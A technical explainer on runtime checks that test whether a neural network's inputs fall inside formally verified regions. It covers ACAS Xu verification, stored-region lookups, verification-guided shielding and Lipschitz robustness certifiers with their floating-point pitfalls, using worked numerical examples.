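# Runtime checks that inputs stay inside a learned component's verified regions

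## Verified regions and the question a runtime check must answer

A neural network is a mathematical function with many parameters, which a training program adjusts until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Neural networks steer vehicles, advise pilots and pick out objects in camera images. For some networks, engineers can prove that the output will have a certain property, but the proof usually covers only some of the inputs that the network could receive. A runtime region check is a program that runs alongside the network and tests whether the proof covers the current input. If it does not, the check hands control to a simpler controller that engineers have verified separately.

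### What a certificate covers

Write N for the network, x for an input (a list of numbers, such as sensor readings) and N(x) for the output. A certificate is a proved statement of this form:

for every x in V, the output N(x) satisfies P.

The set V is the verified region. P is the property, for instance an upper limit on one of the outputs.

In a well-known case from aviation, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, built a proof program and ran it on 45 small networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network reads five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five advisories, which range from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. The system picks the advisory with the lowest score. One property covers an intruder that is far away and slow. If the distance is at least 55,947.691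 feet, the aircraft's own speed is at least 1,145 feet per second and the intruder's speed is at most 60 feet per second, then the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500. V is the set of inputs that satisfy the three inequalities, whatever the angles, and P is the limit of 1,500 on that score.

The program searches for a counterexample, an input in V whose output breaks P. If it exhausts the possibilities without finding one, P holds at all of the infinitely many points in V. Testing cannot prove this, because it can miss a fault between the points tried. Katz and colleagues note that this is true even of the 1.5 million simulated encounters in earlier certification work on the system. But the search can run out of time. For the property above, it succeeded on 41 networks and timed out on the other four, so it is unknown whether the property holds for those four.

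The certificate guarantees nothing about inputs outside V. If two networks agree on every input in V, the same certificate is true of both, however much they differ elsewhere. Being close to V does not guarantee that an input is safe either. Katz and colleagues proved that, around one test input, no change of up to 0.025 in each of the five numbers alters the network's advisory. When they allowed changes of up to 0.05, the program found an input that does alter it. Engineers can sometimes gain some assurance beyond the original boundary by proving a limit on how fast the output can change as the input changes (a Lipschitz bound). V then becomes the larger set that this proof covers.

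Control theory also uses the word "certificate" for something other than the proved statement above. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025), a certificate is a function, learned together with the controller, whose defining conditions a verifier has to check.

### A car and an obstacle

The calculations below use a small invented example. A car drives straight towards a stationary obstacle, and a neural network controls its speed. Ten times a second, the network reads the gap d in metres and the speed v in metres per second, and returns an acceleration u, which the car holds for the next 0.1 s. The fallback controller does not use the network's output. It brakes at a constant 5 m/s², so from speed v it needs v²/(2 × 5) = v²/10 metres to stop, which is 10 m from 10 m/s and 40 m from 20 m/s.

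The setting is close to systems that people have verified. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) cite an emergency-braking system as a precedent for proving safety for a neural controller together with a model of the vehicle.

Let P be the property u ≤ 0, meaning that the network does not speed the car up. Suppose a proof program has shown that P holds on three boxes in the gap-speed plane, and let V be their union.

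| Box | Gap (m) | Speed (m/s) | v²/10 + 0.1v at the box's top speed (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 to 80 | 10 to 20 | 42 |
| B | 25 to 45 | 5 to 15 | 24 |
| C | 12 to 25 | 0 to 10 | 11 |

The last column shows why P is worth proving. During one period of 0.1 s, a car that does not speed up covers at most 0.1v metres. If the gap was at least v²/10 + 0.1v at the start, it is still at least v²/10 at the end, and the fallback can still stop the car. The worst state in each box combines the shortest gap with the highest speed, and in all three boxes the shortest gap exceeds the figure in the last column. So from any state in V, the fallback can still stop the car after one period under the network. This guarantee covers only one period, and the check has to run again each time because the next reading may fall outside V.

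### Four sets of inputs

People who discuss whether an input is "safe" for a network often have different sets in mind, and four of them need separate names.

The operating domain is the set of conditions in which the designers intend the system to work. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, distinguishes an operational domain for the whole system from a more detailed operational design domain for the learned component. The latter guides training data collection and in-service monitoring. The agency adds that the permitted range of one parameter may depend on another. In the braking example, the designers might allow gaps of 5 to 150 m and speeds of 0 to 25 m/s, but exclude every pair with d < v²/10, because even the fallback cannot stop in time from there. For aircraft, *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for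 Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) proposes describing the domain by parameters and categories of data instead of the driving scenarios customary for cars.

Another set contains the inputs that are likely under the training distribution. Its boundary depends on a chosen probability threshold, and it need not match the operating domain. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from an industrial working group, points out that nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown, as it is for a car on open roads. Learning theory offers guarantees for inputs from the same distribution as the training data, but they apply to the error rate over the whole distribution, not to any single input, and they can require very many training samples. The white paper calculates that, under one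 standard bound, a model with a complexity measure of 100,000 would need about 10¹⁵ training samples to keep the gap between training error and operational error near one in 100,000.

The third set is V. The fourth contains the inputs x for which N(x) satisfies P, whether or not anyone has proved it. For most networks, nobody can determine this set completely.

If the proof is correct, V lies inside the fourth set. The condition matters a little, because Katz and colleagues ran their program in floating-point arithmetic and say that their precautions against rounding error do not guarantee soundness. V is usually much smaller than the fourth set, sometimes because nobody has tried to verify the rest and sometimes because the available methods fail to. Deciding such properties is NP-complete, so the time needed can grow very quickly with the size of the network, and some proofs never finish.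 Other methods save time by replacing the exact set of inputs with a larger, simpler one. Delseny and colleagues call these methods sound but incomplete, meaning that whatever they prove is true but they leave some true properties unproved.

"Behaves well" also means only that the component satisfies P, and P itself can be wrong, as one of the ACAS Xu properties was. It required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and slow. The program found violations in 35 networks, but the researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory.

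No other inclusion among the four sets holds in general. The state d = 20 m, v = 1 m/s lies in box C, but the training drives may not include any approach like that, so V can contain unlikely inputs. The training data may include hundreds of approaches at 22 m/s, a speed outside every box. The network may brake sensibly at a gap of 200 m, which is outside the operating domain. The operating domain also includes conditions that the network's inputs do not record. On ice, the gap and speed can be inside box A while the tyres cannot deliver 5 m/s², and a test on d and v alone cannot detect this.

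Delseny and colleagues draw a diagram of three nested areas: the nominal domain, a wider one in which the component still copes, and a still wider one in which the surrounding system contains the component's failure. The diagram is useful for showing how a system degrades, but it describes these four sets poorly because they overlap without nesting neatly. In the example, the three boxes fill only about a fifth of the operating domain by area. Regulators, however, ask about the whole domain. A 2026 discussion paper by EASA calls for evidence that a system works safely "within its declared operational domain". A region check is one way to handle this gap, since it lets the network act only on the part of the domain that the proof covers.

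### False alarms and misses

A check can make two kinds of error. A false alarm occurs when it rejects an input in V, and a miss occurs when it accepts an input outside V. Three readings from the car show the possible consequences of each.

At d = 60 m and v = 18 m/s the state is in box A, so the check should accept it. If it raises a false alarm, the fallback brakes hard and stops the car within 32.4 m, far short of the obstacle. The hard braking annoys the passengers but injures nobody.

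At d = 35 m and v = 17 m/s, the state is outside V, because box B ends at 15 m/s and box A begins at 45 m. Suppose the network would command u = −4 here, which is good braking. Accepting this input would still count as a miss by the check, but it would cause no harm.

The reading d = 51 m, v = 22 m/s is also outside V, since box A ends at 20 m/s. Suppose the network commands u = +2 at this reading, when the fallback needs 48.4 m to stop and has 51 m. One period later, the speed is 22.2 m/s, the gap is 48.8 m and the fallback needs 49.3 m. Even if the check rejects this next reading, the car hits the obstacle at about 2 m/s. If the network had kept the speed constant, the fallback could still have stopped the car in time.

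Both of the last two cases are misses, but the network fails in only one of them. A miss rate measured against V therefore doesn't estimate how often the network goes wrong, and will often be much higher. Some monitors are instead meant to catch only the inputs that lead to bad outputs. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023), a paper on drones that navigate by camera, uses such a monitor to trigger a fallback when the perception network is unreliable. While the system runs, however, nobody knows which unproved inputs the network will handle well. An engineer who wants the certificate to carry over into operation has to count misses against V, and to accept that the check will correctly reject many inputs, such as the one at 35 m, that the network would have handled well. The way to reduce those rejections is to enlarge V, because a more lenient check would also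 accept the reading at 51 m.

### Two families of check

An exact membership test decides whether x is in V. For the car, this takes at most twelve comparisons, four per box. If the readings of d and v are exact, the test makes no errors of either kind. A variant stores no boxes and instead tries to prove P around each input as it arrives.

The other family computes a novelty score, which grows as the input looks less like the training data, and rejects inputs whose score exceeds a threshold. This requires no description of V, which may be infeasible to produce for a camera image with a million pixels. But the score measures how unfamiliar the input is, not whether it lies in V. The reading at 51 m and 22 m/s, familiar from hundreds of drives, would get a low score and pass. The reading from the car moving at 1 m/s in box C would get a high score and cause a false alarm. Delseny and colleagues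 wrote in 2021 that the reliability of such monitors "is not guaranteed".

Some novelty checks do carry a firm guarantee, but it doesn't cover whether an input is inside V. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) describes a monitor that compares the pattern of active units inside the network with the patterns that occurred on known data. It is guaranteed to raise an alarm only when the pattern is new. The monitor can still raise an alarm for an input inside V or miss one outside it.

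In the braking example, a program could skip the input test and simply block the command u whenever it is positive. For a property this simple, that is the better design. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) describes such a monitor for a neural car controller. The monitor checks each action against a condition derived from a proved model of the car, and a fallback overwrites any action that fails. A region check is useful when the output alone is not enough to determine whether P holds. For example, if an image classifier returns "no pedestrian", the program cannot tell from that answer whether it is right. Similarly, a robustness property concerns the outputs for all neighbouring inputs, and the network never computes most of those outputs. The braking example uses the rule u ≤ 0 in place of such properties to keep the arithmetic short.

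After a rejection, another controller must take over. This is usually done with the Simplex architecture, in which a monitor switches between an unverified high-performance controller and a verified fallback. The fallback also has limits. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* warns that a drone's emergency landing can end in trees or on a road, so its controller steers the drone during normal flight to keep a safe recovery area within reach. For the car, the corresponding condition is d ≥ v²/10, and a rejection after the car has violated this condition comes too late to prevent the collision.

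## Looking up the input in stored verified regions

In the braking example, the membership test takes at most twelve comparisons because V has only three boxes. For a real network, V may have thousands or millions of regions, and the check has to search them within one control period, using only onboard memory. Before deployment, engineers divide the input space into pieces and run a proof program on each. They then store a list of the pieces where the proof succeeded or, in some designs, the pieces where it did not succeed.

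### Shapes, storage and search

Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, made an early proposal for such a check. They described parts of an ACAS Xu network's input space by a centre and a radius. A clustering program grouped 2,662,704 inputs with known advisories into clusters that shared an advisory. Reluplex then tried to prove that the network gives this advisory everywhere within a certain distance of the cluster's centre. The proofs succeeded for 177 regions, although in 52 of these they rule out only particular wrong advisories. In one region, the network answers "clear of conflict" for every normalised input x that satisfies

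|x₁ − 0.19| + |x₂ − 0.31| + |x₃ − 0.28| + |x₄ − 0.33| + |x₅ − 0.33| ≤ 0.28.

Păsăreanu and her co-authors call this a contract, in which the inequality is the assumption and the advisory is the guarantee. They proposed "run-time guards" that would detect inputs outside the contracts and trigger a fail-safe action. Such a guard would need only about 4 kB to store all 177 regions, at six numbers each, and 885 subtractions for a full scan.

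A ball's weakness is that it covers little space. With distance measured as above, a ball in n dimensions fills only 1/n! of the smallest box around it, which is 1/120 for five inputs. A box needs only slightly more storage (2n numbers) and takes at most 2n comparisons to test. A polytope, the set of points that satisfy m linear inequalities, needs m(n + 1) numbers and about mn multiplications, but it can fit the verified set better. If a network consists of rectified linear units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, the set where a linear property holds is a union of polytopes. But the number of polytopes can grow exponentially with the size of the network, and most of the work below uses boxes.

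The simplest search tests the regions one after another, so its running time grows in proportion to their number. With 60,000 boxes and eight input variables, the list takes 3.8 MB at four bytes per number, and an input that lies in none of the boxes requires between 60,000 and 960,000 comparisons. A tree can shorten the search by storing an outer box around each group of neighbouring boxes, so that the program skips the whole group if the input lies outside the outer box. This works well with few input variables, but with many the outer boxes tend to overlap, and the program may still have to visit much of the list.

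If all the boxes share the same grid lines, the program can look up the cell directly instead of searching the list. On each axis, it finds the interval that contains the reading, which takes about log₂ g comparisons for g intervals. The interval numbers give the address of a bit, which is 1 for a verified cell and 0 for an unverified one. The lookup time no longer depends on the number of regions, but the table takes gⁿ bits of memory for n inputs. With 40 intervals per axis, this is 8 kB for three inputs, 12.8 MB for five and 1.3 million GB for ten. A program can save memory by storing only the verified cells, but the engineers still have to attempt a proof for every cell. Stored regions therefore suit networks with few inputs, while networks that take camera images need the variant that attempts a proof around each input.

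A missing entry causes false alarms if the list contains verified boxes, but misses if it contains unverified ones. A list of unverified boxes also needs a separate test of the grid's outer limits, because an input beyond them matches no entry and would pass the check. The type of list also matters when engineers shorten it by replacing several boxes with the smallest box around them. Merging verified boxes this way creates misses. For example, the smallest box around the car's boxes A and B also contains the reading at 35 m and 17 m/s, which no proof covers. Merging unverified boxes creates only false alarms.

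### The ACAS Xu safety net

The original ACAS Xu logic is a table that scores each advisory at every point of a grid of encounters. Katz and colleagues put its size at over 2 GB, compared with less than 3 MB for the 45 networks that could replace it. The networks only approximate the table, so Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) proposed keeping the parts of the table that the networks might get wrong, in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*.

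The table's grid lines divide the input space into boxes. A box passes if a proof program can show that every advisory the network can give inside it is also one that the table gives at one of the box's corners. Otherwise the box goes on a stored list with its table entries. In flight, a check module looks for the current state in this list once a second. If the state lies in a stored box, the system uses the table; otherwise it runs the network. The fallback is part of the original table, so switching to it doesn't require a manoeuvre, as it does for the car.

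D_T contains a single advisory in 87% of the boxes. If one of these boxes passes, the network agrees with the table throughout it. The other boxes straddle a border between advisories. In those boxes the network may give any of the corner advisories, so it can still differ from the table at a particular point.

Damour and colleagues demonstrated the method on part of the problem. They assumed that the aircraft had already lost vertical separation and fixed the two speeds at 438 and 414 feet per second. The remaining inputs, the distance and two angles, produced 304,000 boxes. A fast approximate prover processed them in about 15 minutes, and slower exact provers then took 48 to 63 hours on the boxes it had left undecided. Each speed has 12 values in the table and therefore 11 intervals, so freeing both speeds would multiply the number of boxes by 121, to 36.8 million. The researchers justified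 fixing the speeds by arguing that the chosen values are the worst case most of the time, which is weaker than a proof for every speed.

### Storing grid points instead of boxes

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, extended the method to different times before the aircraft meet and to vertical advisories. They worked with two simplified open-source systems, HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents. They ran the networks on every grid point instead of using a proof program, and stored the points where the advisory was wrong. The same grid points served for training and checking, which is legitimate because the aim is to reproduce a finite table, not to generalise from a sample.

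| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points, all networks together | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Share of grid points stored | 0.35% | 2.23% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the stored points | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total memory | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Mean time per advisory on a desktop processor | 20 µs | 46 µs |
| For comparison: a plain array with one byte per grid point | 2.1 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

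Lookups are more than fast enough for a system that updates once a second, although the timings come from a workstation, not flight hardware. Memory use depends heavily on the data structure. Christensen and colleagues stored the points in a k-d tree, which splits the points on one coordinate at a time. It needs 210 to 280 bytes per point, about a third of what an ordinary Python dictionary uses. They calculate that 13 to 17 bytes per point would be enough, and that this change alone would shrink the VCAS system to about 20 MiB.

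They compare their totals with the 4 GiB that the full ACAS X logic needs, but the new networks reproduce only the best advisory at each point and drop the scores. An array that does the same needs one byte per point, and the last row of the table gives its size, from a simple calculation. For both systems, this array is smaller than the safety net as built. With the compact encoding, the VCAS safety net would be smaller than the array, but the HCAS safety net, whose networks alone take 3.22 MiB, would not.

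Networks might save more memory on the full problem, which is much larger. HCAS fixes both speeds at 200 feet per second, and Christensen and colleagues estimate that a comparable grid over the full range of conditions would have about 1.2 billion states for each part of ACAS Xu that has its own network. If the networks still failed on 0.35% of those states, each part would need 4.2 million entries. These would take up almost 900 MB at the present 210 bytes per entry, or about 90 MB in a compact form. The flight computer that the researchers cite has 512 MB of memory. The failure rate could also rise, because the full policy is more complicated. The researchers present their figures as a demonstration of the method and warn against reading them as a size estimate for a certified system.

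The guarantee also differs from the one in 2021. A proof about a box covers every state inside it, whereas Christensen and colleagues checked only the grid points. In operation, their system first rounds each state to the nearest grid point, so angles become multiples of 9° and a distance of 51,000 feet becomes 48,000. The network receives the rounded state too, so the combined system behaves exactly like a table read at the nearest point. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) had already proposed such rounding, because it leaves a network with a finite number of possible inputs that a program can check one by one, and reports acceptable accuracy for ACAS Xu. According to Christensen and colleagues, however, the original table-based implementations interpolate between grid points. The 100% agreement that they report therefore applies only to the grid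 points and does not show how well the rounded answers suit the states in between.

In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) replaced the network with a binary decision diagram, a graph in which each node tests one bit of the input and identical subgraphs appear only once. An ACAS Xu grid point takes 30 bits, so a lookup takes a few dozen steps at most, however irregular the regions are. Each of the five tables shrank from 944 MB to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB with every advisory intact. For networks with a safety net, Boniol and colleagues cite an earlier figure of at least 65 MB per table. On a small embedded board, the diagram took 7.4 µs on average, compared with 514 µs for the network. Like the networks of Christensen and colleagues, the diagram omits the scores, which the system needs when it faces several intruders at once.

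Boniol and colleagues also compared five of the older networks with the tables. The networks matched 92% to 99% of the "clear of conflict" entries but only 57% to 70% of the entries that call for a turn. An average agreement rate hides this gap because most entries are "clear of conflict". A safety net for these networks would have to store a large share of the states in which an aircraft needs to turn, which matter most. The exact diagram therefore looks like the better choice for ACAS Xu at present, at least with a single intruder. It is possible only because ACAS Xu has a complete table of correct answers, which most learned controllers lack.

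### Verification-guided shielding

Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used stored regions for controllers that have no reference table. Their fallback is a shield, a program that checks each proposed action against a formal safety rule and replaces any action that breaks it. Running the shield at every step is slow, so they run it only in regions where they could not verify the network.

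Their main test, Particle World, is a simulation in which an agent moves across a plane towards a target. The network's eight inputs are the distances to the nearest obstacle in four directions and the coordinates of the agent and the target. The rule forbids any step longer than the distance to the obstacle in that direction. The researchers picked the five best of more than 250 trained agents. None of them collided in 100 random trials, but a proof program found that each would break the rule on some inputs.

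The method has five steps:

1. A program called ε-ProVe splits the input space and samples points in each region. If it finds no violation, it labels the region safe. If it does find one, it either splits the region further or labels it unsafe.
2. Marabou, an exact proof program, checks every region with the label "safe". If it finds a counterexample, the region moves to the unsafe list.
3. A clustering program merges unsafe regions into fewer, larger ones.
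4. A solver rewrites the merged list as one logical formula and simplifies it.
5. At each time step, the agent looks up its input in the unsafe list and runs the shield only if it finds a match.

The second step is necessary because sampling can miss a violation, so ε-ProVe offers only a high probability that a region is safe. Sampling is still worth running first because listing all the safe regions exactly is #P-hard (as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula), and sampling quickly finds candidates that have a good chance of being proved safe. Regions labelled "unsafe" need no further check, because sampling has already found a violation in them. For Particle World, the splitting took four to eight minutes per agent and the proofs took 1.4 to 2.3 hours, with a cluster of 160 processors available. Any reimplementation needs to handle timeouts carefully, because the published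 pseudocode moves a region only when Marabou finds a counterexample. A query that reaches the three-hour limit without an answer would therefore leave an unproved region among the safe ones.

The first two steps left about 60,000 unsafe regions on average in Particle World, and searching them at every time step could cancel the time saved. Clustering merges regions so that there are fewer to search. A merged region may include inputs that Marabou has verified, for which the shield then runs unnecessarily, but merging never removes an unsafe input from the list. The logical formula ran slightly slower than the list of regions, and Corsi and colleagues left it out of their timings.

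| | Particle World | Mapless Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Time per episode with the shield always on (network alone = 1) | 31 to 40 | 4.4 to 4.8 |
| Share of steps with the guided shield active | 29% to 45% | 1% to 62% |
| Time per episode with the guided shield | 13 to 22 | 1.5 to 3.6 |
| Saving compared with the full shield | 41% to 65% | 21% to 71% |

Each range covers five agents. The absolute slowdowns reflect the researchers' choice to encode 1,000 formulas in the shield, so the relative savings are more informative. The figures also give a rough estimate of the lookup time. For one agent in Mapless Navigation, a simulated robot task, the full shield raised the time per step from 1 network run to 4.5, so the shield adds about 3.5 runs. The guided shield was active in 1.3% of steps, which should add about 0.05, yet the measured time was 1.6. Most of the remaining 0.55 is presumably the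 lookup. The same arithmetic for Particle World gives between one and five network runs per lookup. This overhead is acceptable mainly because the networks are tiny, with two hidden layers of 16 or 32 units.

In Particle World, the agents collided in 0.2% to 0.6% of cases without a shield and never with the full shield. The full shield changed only 5% to 11% of the actions, so the guided version still ran it three to eight times as often as needed. The collision figures don't cover the guided version, so the claim that it is equally safe rests on the proofs. For Mapless Navigation, Corsi and colleagues skipped the second step to save time, so the largest saving in the table has only a probabilistic guarantee.

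### What an exact lookup guarantees

If the list of verified regions is correct, the certificate holds for every input that the lookup finds in one of them, even if the input is rare or unfamiliar. This requires no assumption about how the inputs are distributed. The guarantee still depends on the inputs, the property and the code.

The lookup checks only the numbers the program receives. If a sensor reports a gap of 60 m when the true gap is 30 m, the lookup finds the reading in box A, and the certificate correctly guarantees that the network will not speed the car up at that reading. But the argument that the fallback can still stop the car fails, because it depends on the true gap. Deciding membership from uncertain readings requires larger margins and separate methods. Some hazards don't appear in the inputs. In Mapless Navigation, an obstacle can stand between two of the robot's seven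 distance measurements, so Corsi and colleagues claim compliance with their rules but not freedom from collisions.

A property can be wrong, as one of the ACAS Xu properties was, or weaker than it looks. Corsi and colleagues typically counted a violation only when the wrong action won by a given margin, so a region can pass even if the network narrowly prefers a forbidden action somewhere in it. For ACAS Xu, the safety net defines correct behaviour by the tables. When Boniol and colleagues tested the ten properties from the Reluplex work on the exact tables, four failed on at least one table. A network that copied the tables perfectly would violate the same four. This does not strictly contradict the Reluplex results, because Katz and colleagues had not proved all ten properties for all 45 networks. But it shows that agreeing with the tables and satisfying the properties are different requirements,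 and Boniol and colleagues leave open which should be the reference.

The check has to use the same numbers as the network. The contracts of Păsăreanu and colleagues apply to normalised inputs, so a guard that scales a distance slightly differently from the network may accept an input that the proof does not cover. Rounding can have a similar effect at the edge of a box. A speed of 20.0000001 m/s becomes exactly 20 when a program stores it as a 32-bit number, and so falls inside box A. This can do harm only if the network works from the more precise number. Engineers can allow for such differences by shrinking each verified box slightly, though this causes a few false alarms.

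A finite list makes some of this testable. Boniol and colleagues generated about 1.5 million lines of C code from their diagrams and compared the code's answers with every entry in the tables. Engineers can't test every point in a region of continuous inputs, so the lookup code needs its own proof or a conventional software review. The list is also valid for only one set of network weights. If engineers retrain the network or compress its weights to fit a smaller processor, they have to repeat the proofs, because a box that passed before may now contain a violation.

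## Computing a certificate for each input as it arrives

Stored regions become impractical when a network has many inputs. Even a tiny colour photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of test images, consists of 3,072 numbers, and no memory could hold a grid with 3,072 axes. The alternative is to store nothing and try to prove the property around each input after it arrives, within one control period. If the proof succeeds, the system uses the network's answer, and otherwise the fallback takes over. The system never lists the verified region, which is the set of inputs for which the proof attempt succeeds.

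The property to be proved is usually robustness, which means that every input within distance ε of the current input x gets the same answer as x. The proof has to finish within one control period.

### The margin test

Consider a classifier that returns one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. Let j be the winning class at x. For every other class i, the margin is the winner's lead over i:

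mᵢ(x) = Nⱼ(x) − Nᵢ(x).

Suppose that Lᵢ is a Lipschitz bound on this margin, so that for any two inputs x and x′

|mᵢ(x) − mᵢ(x′)| ≤ Lᵢ · ‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the straight-line distance between them. If x′ lies within ε of x, the margin at x′ is lower by at most Lᵢε:

mᵢ(x′) ≥ mᵢ(x) − Lᵢε.

If mᵢ(x) > Lᵢε for every class i, all the margins stay positive and the network predicts class j everywhere within ε of x. The test needs one run of the network, then one multiplication and one comparison per class.

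The bounds come from the network's weights. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, which can increase the distance between two points by at most a fixed factor, the matrix's operator norm. Rectified linear units never increase the distance. In the last layer, only the difference between the matrix rows for j and i affects the margin, so the factor for that layer is the length of this difference vector. Lᵢ is the product of these factors.

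For example, take a classifier with three classes and two hidden layers whose stretch factors are 2 and 1.6. If the row differences have lengths 2.5 and 3.75, the two bounds are 2 × 1.6 × 2.5 = 8 and 2 × 1.6 × 3.75 = 12. An image gets the scores 4.1, 2.6 and 0.5, so the margins are 1.5 and 3.6. With ε = 0.15, the margins can shrink by at most 1.2 and 1.8, so the image passes. With ε = 0.2, the first margin could shrink by 1.6, which is more than 1.5, so the image fails. The bounds are usually too high, because the product assumes that every layer stretches the same pair of points as much as it can, which rarely happens. An image can therefore fail even when every nearby image gets the same answer.

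A pass proves that the answer is stable, but the answer can still be wrong. For example, a network that gives every image the same scores, with "cat" highest, has Lᵢ = 0 and passes the test on every image.

### A certifier verified in Dafny

In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) implemented the margin test in Dafny, a programming language with a tool for proving that code meets its specification. Their program computes the Lipschitz bounds once for each network, then checks each output against them.

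Computing the bounds is the harder part, because operator norms require an iterative approximation. The common method, power iteration, approaches the norm from below, so if it stops early, the bound is too low and the test can pass unstable answers. Tobler and colleagues used Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. It repeatedly replaces the matrix M by MᵀM, which squares the norm. It then takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never less than the resulting matrix's norm, and undoes the squarings with further square roots. For a matrix with 2 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the true norm is 2, and the method gives 2.236 before the first step, 2.031 after one step and 2.001 after two. The Dafny proof takes a few standard facts of linear algebra as axioms, including the two that this method relies on.

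Checking an output takes about 8 ms, including reading and printing it, and this time does not depend on the network's size. The results for three sets of 10,000 test images are:

| | MNIST (handwritten digits) | Fashion MNIST (clothing) | CIFAR-10 (photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation bound ε | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.141 |
| Correct answers | 98.4% | 89.1% | 57.7% |
| Certified answers | 95.74% | 83.65% | 46.12% |
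| Certified and correct answers | 95.40% | 79.54% | 35.95% |
| Time to compute the bounds | 17 minutes | 20 minutes | 19 hours |

The last two percentages for CIFAR-10 differ by about ten points, so more than a fifth of the certified answers are stable but wrong. A runtime check built on this test would send 54% of the CIFAR-10 images to the fallback, even if no one had crafted inputs to fail it. The results depend on a training method that rewards small Lipschitz bounds, and the program handles only simple, fully connected networks.

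The perturbations are also small. For CIFAR-10, the bound of 0.141 allows one of the 3,072 values to change by about 36 brightness steps out of 255, or about 1,290 of them to change by one step each. Dirt on a lens would usually change an image far more.

The training method and the margin test come from Leino, Wang and Fredrikson's *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021). Tobler and colleagues found faults in the certifier that accompanied it. The program left every class whose score equalled the winning score out of the comparison, instead of leaving out only the winning class. When all the scores were equal, it had nothing left to compare and certified the output for any ε, even though the slightest change may break such a tie. For all three image sets, Tobler and colleagues showed that an attacker who knows the weights can search for an input with all scores at zero, which the program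 then certifies.

Another fault made the bounds too low for layers with very small weights. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary digit classifier and repeatedly halved the weights of one layer while doubling those of the next, which leaves the answers essentially unchanged. The old program then reported that 98.42% of the test images were both correctly classified and robust at ε = 1.58, but the researchers found perturbations that changed the answer for 8,682 of the images it had certified. Both faults were programming errors, which a proof that the method is correct cannot rule out.

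### Real numbers and floating point

Computers usually store numbers in floating point, with a limited number of digits, and round the result of every operation. The Dafny program avoids rounding by using exact fractions, but its proof covers only a network that also calculates exactly, and deployed networks round. Rounding can make two scores differ by a fixed amount however close the inputs are, so no Lipschitz bound, however large, holds for the deployed network.

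Murray, one of the three researchers, followed this up in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) by searching for inputs that the verified certifier passes even though the rounded network changes its answer within ε. The search found such inputs for all three networks, but only at values of ε between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search among ordinary images at the values of ε in the table found no false certificates.

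The result changes if an attacker can choose the weights. Murray added 1,000,000 to every output of the digit classifier's last hidden layer and subtracted the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes essentially cancel. In float32, the usual 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers near one million are 1/16 apart, so if a program adds 0.3 to 1,000,000 and then subtracts 1,000,000, it gets 0.3125. The altered network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, and the certifier passed 9,549 of them at ε = 0.3. For 24 of these, the search found another image within ε that the network classified differently. The same attack produced 204 false certificates for Fashion MNIST and 370 for CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of the certified images. The true numbers may be higher, because the search is not exhaustive.

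Murray's corrected test subtracts two allowances for rounding from the margin. The answer is stable if, for every class i,

m̂ᵢ(x) − Lᵢε − Eₓ − E_ball > 0.

Here m̂ᵢ(x) is the margin between the rounded network's scores, Eₓ bounds its rounding error at x, and E_ball bounds the rounding error at every input within ε of x. Subtracting Eₓ from m̂ᵢ(x) gives a lower bound on the exact margin at x. Subtracting Lᵢε as well gives a lower bound on the exact margin at any input within ε of x, and then subtracting E_ball gives a lower bound on the rounded margin there. In the example with ε = 0.15, the smaller margin exceeds Lᵢε by 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3, so the image still passes if Eₓ and E_ball add up to less than 0.3. A separate calculation rules out numbers too large for the format.

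On five of the six networks that Murray tested, the correction lowered the certified share by 0.2 to 6.1 percentage points. On the sixth, CIFAR-10, the share fell from 46.12% to 18.90%. The rounding allowances grow with the size of the input, and CIFAR-10 images are large vectors compared with the tiny perturbation under test. Network size does not explain the larger drop, because a character classifier with the same architecture lost only 1.16 points. Measuring the difference from a 64-bit run of the same image gives tighter allowances and raises the CIFAR-10 share to 32.95%. Murray proposes this measurement for tests before deployment, so 18.90% is the better guide to a runtime check.

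The corrected test takes 2 to 8 ms per input on a laptop. Murray also computed the CIFAR-10 bounds in 19.5 seconds instead of many hours by running Gram iteration in 64-bit floating point and tracking its rounding errors. ERAN, a public tool that traces a whole set of inputs through the network, took 92 to 547 ms per image on a graphics processor. In exact arithmetic, ERAN certified correct answers for 41.26% of the CIFAR-10 images, compared with 35.95% for the margin test, but ERAN's certificates covered a smaller set of perturbations. When Murray applied a deliberately lenient allowance for float32 rounding, ERAN's share fell to 3.00%, compared with 16.96% for the corrected margin test.

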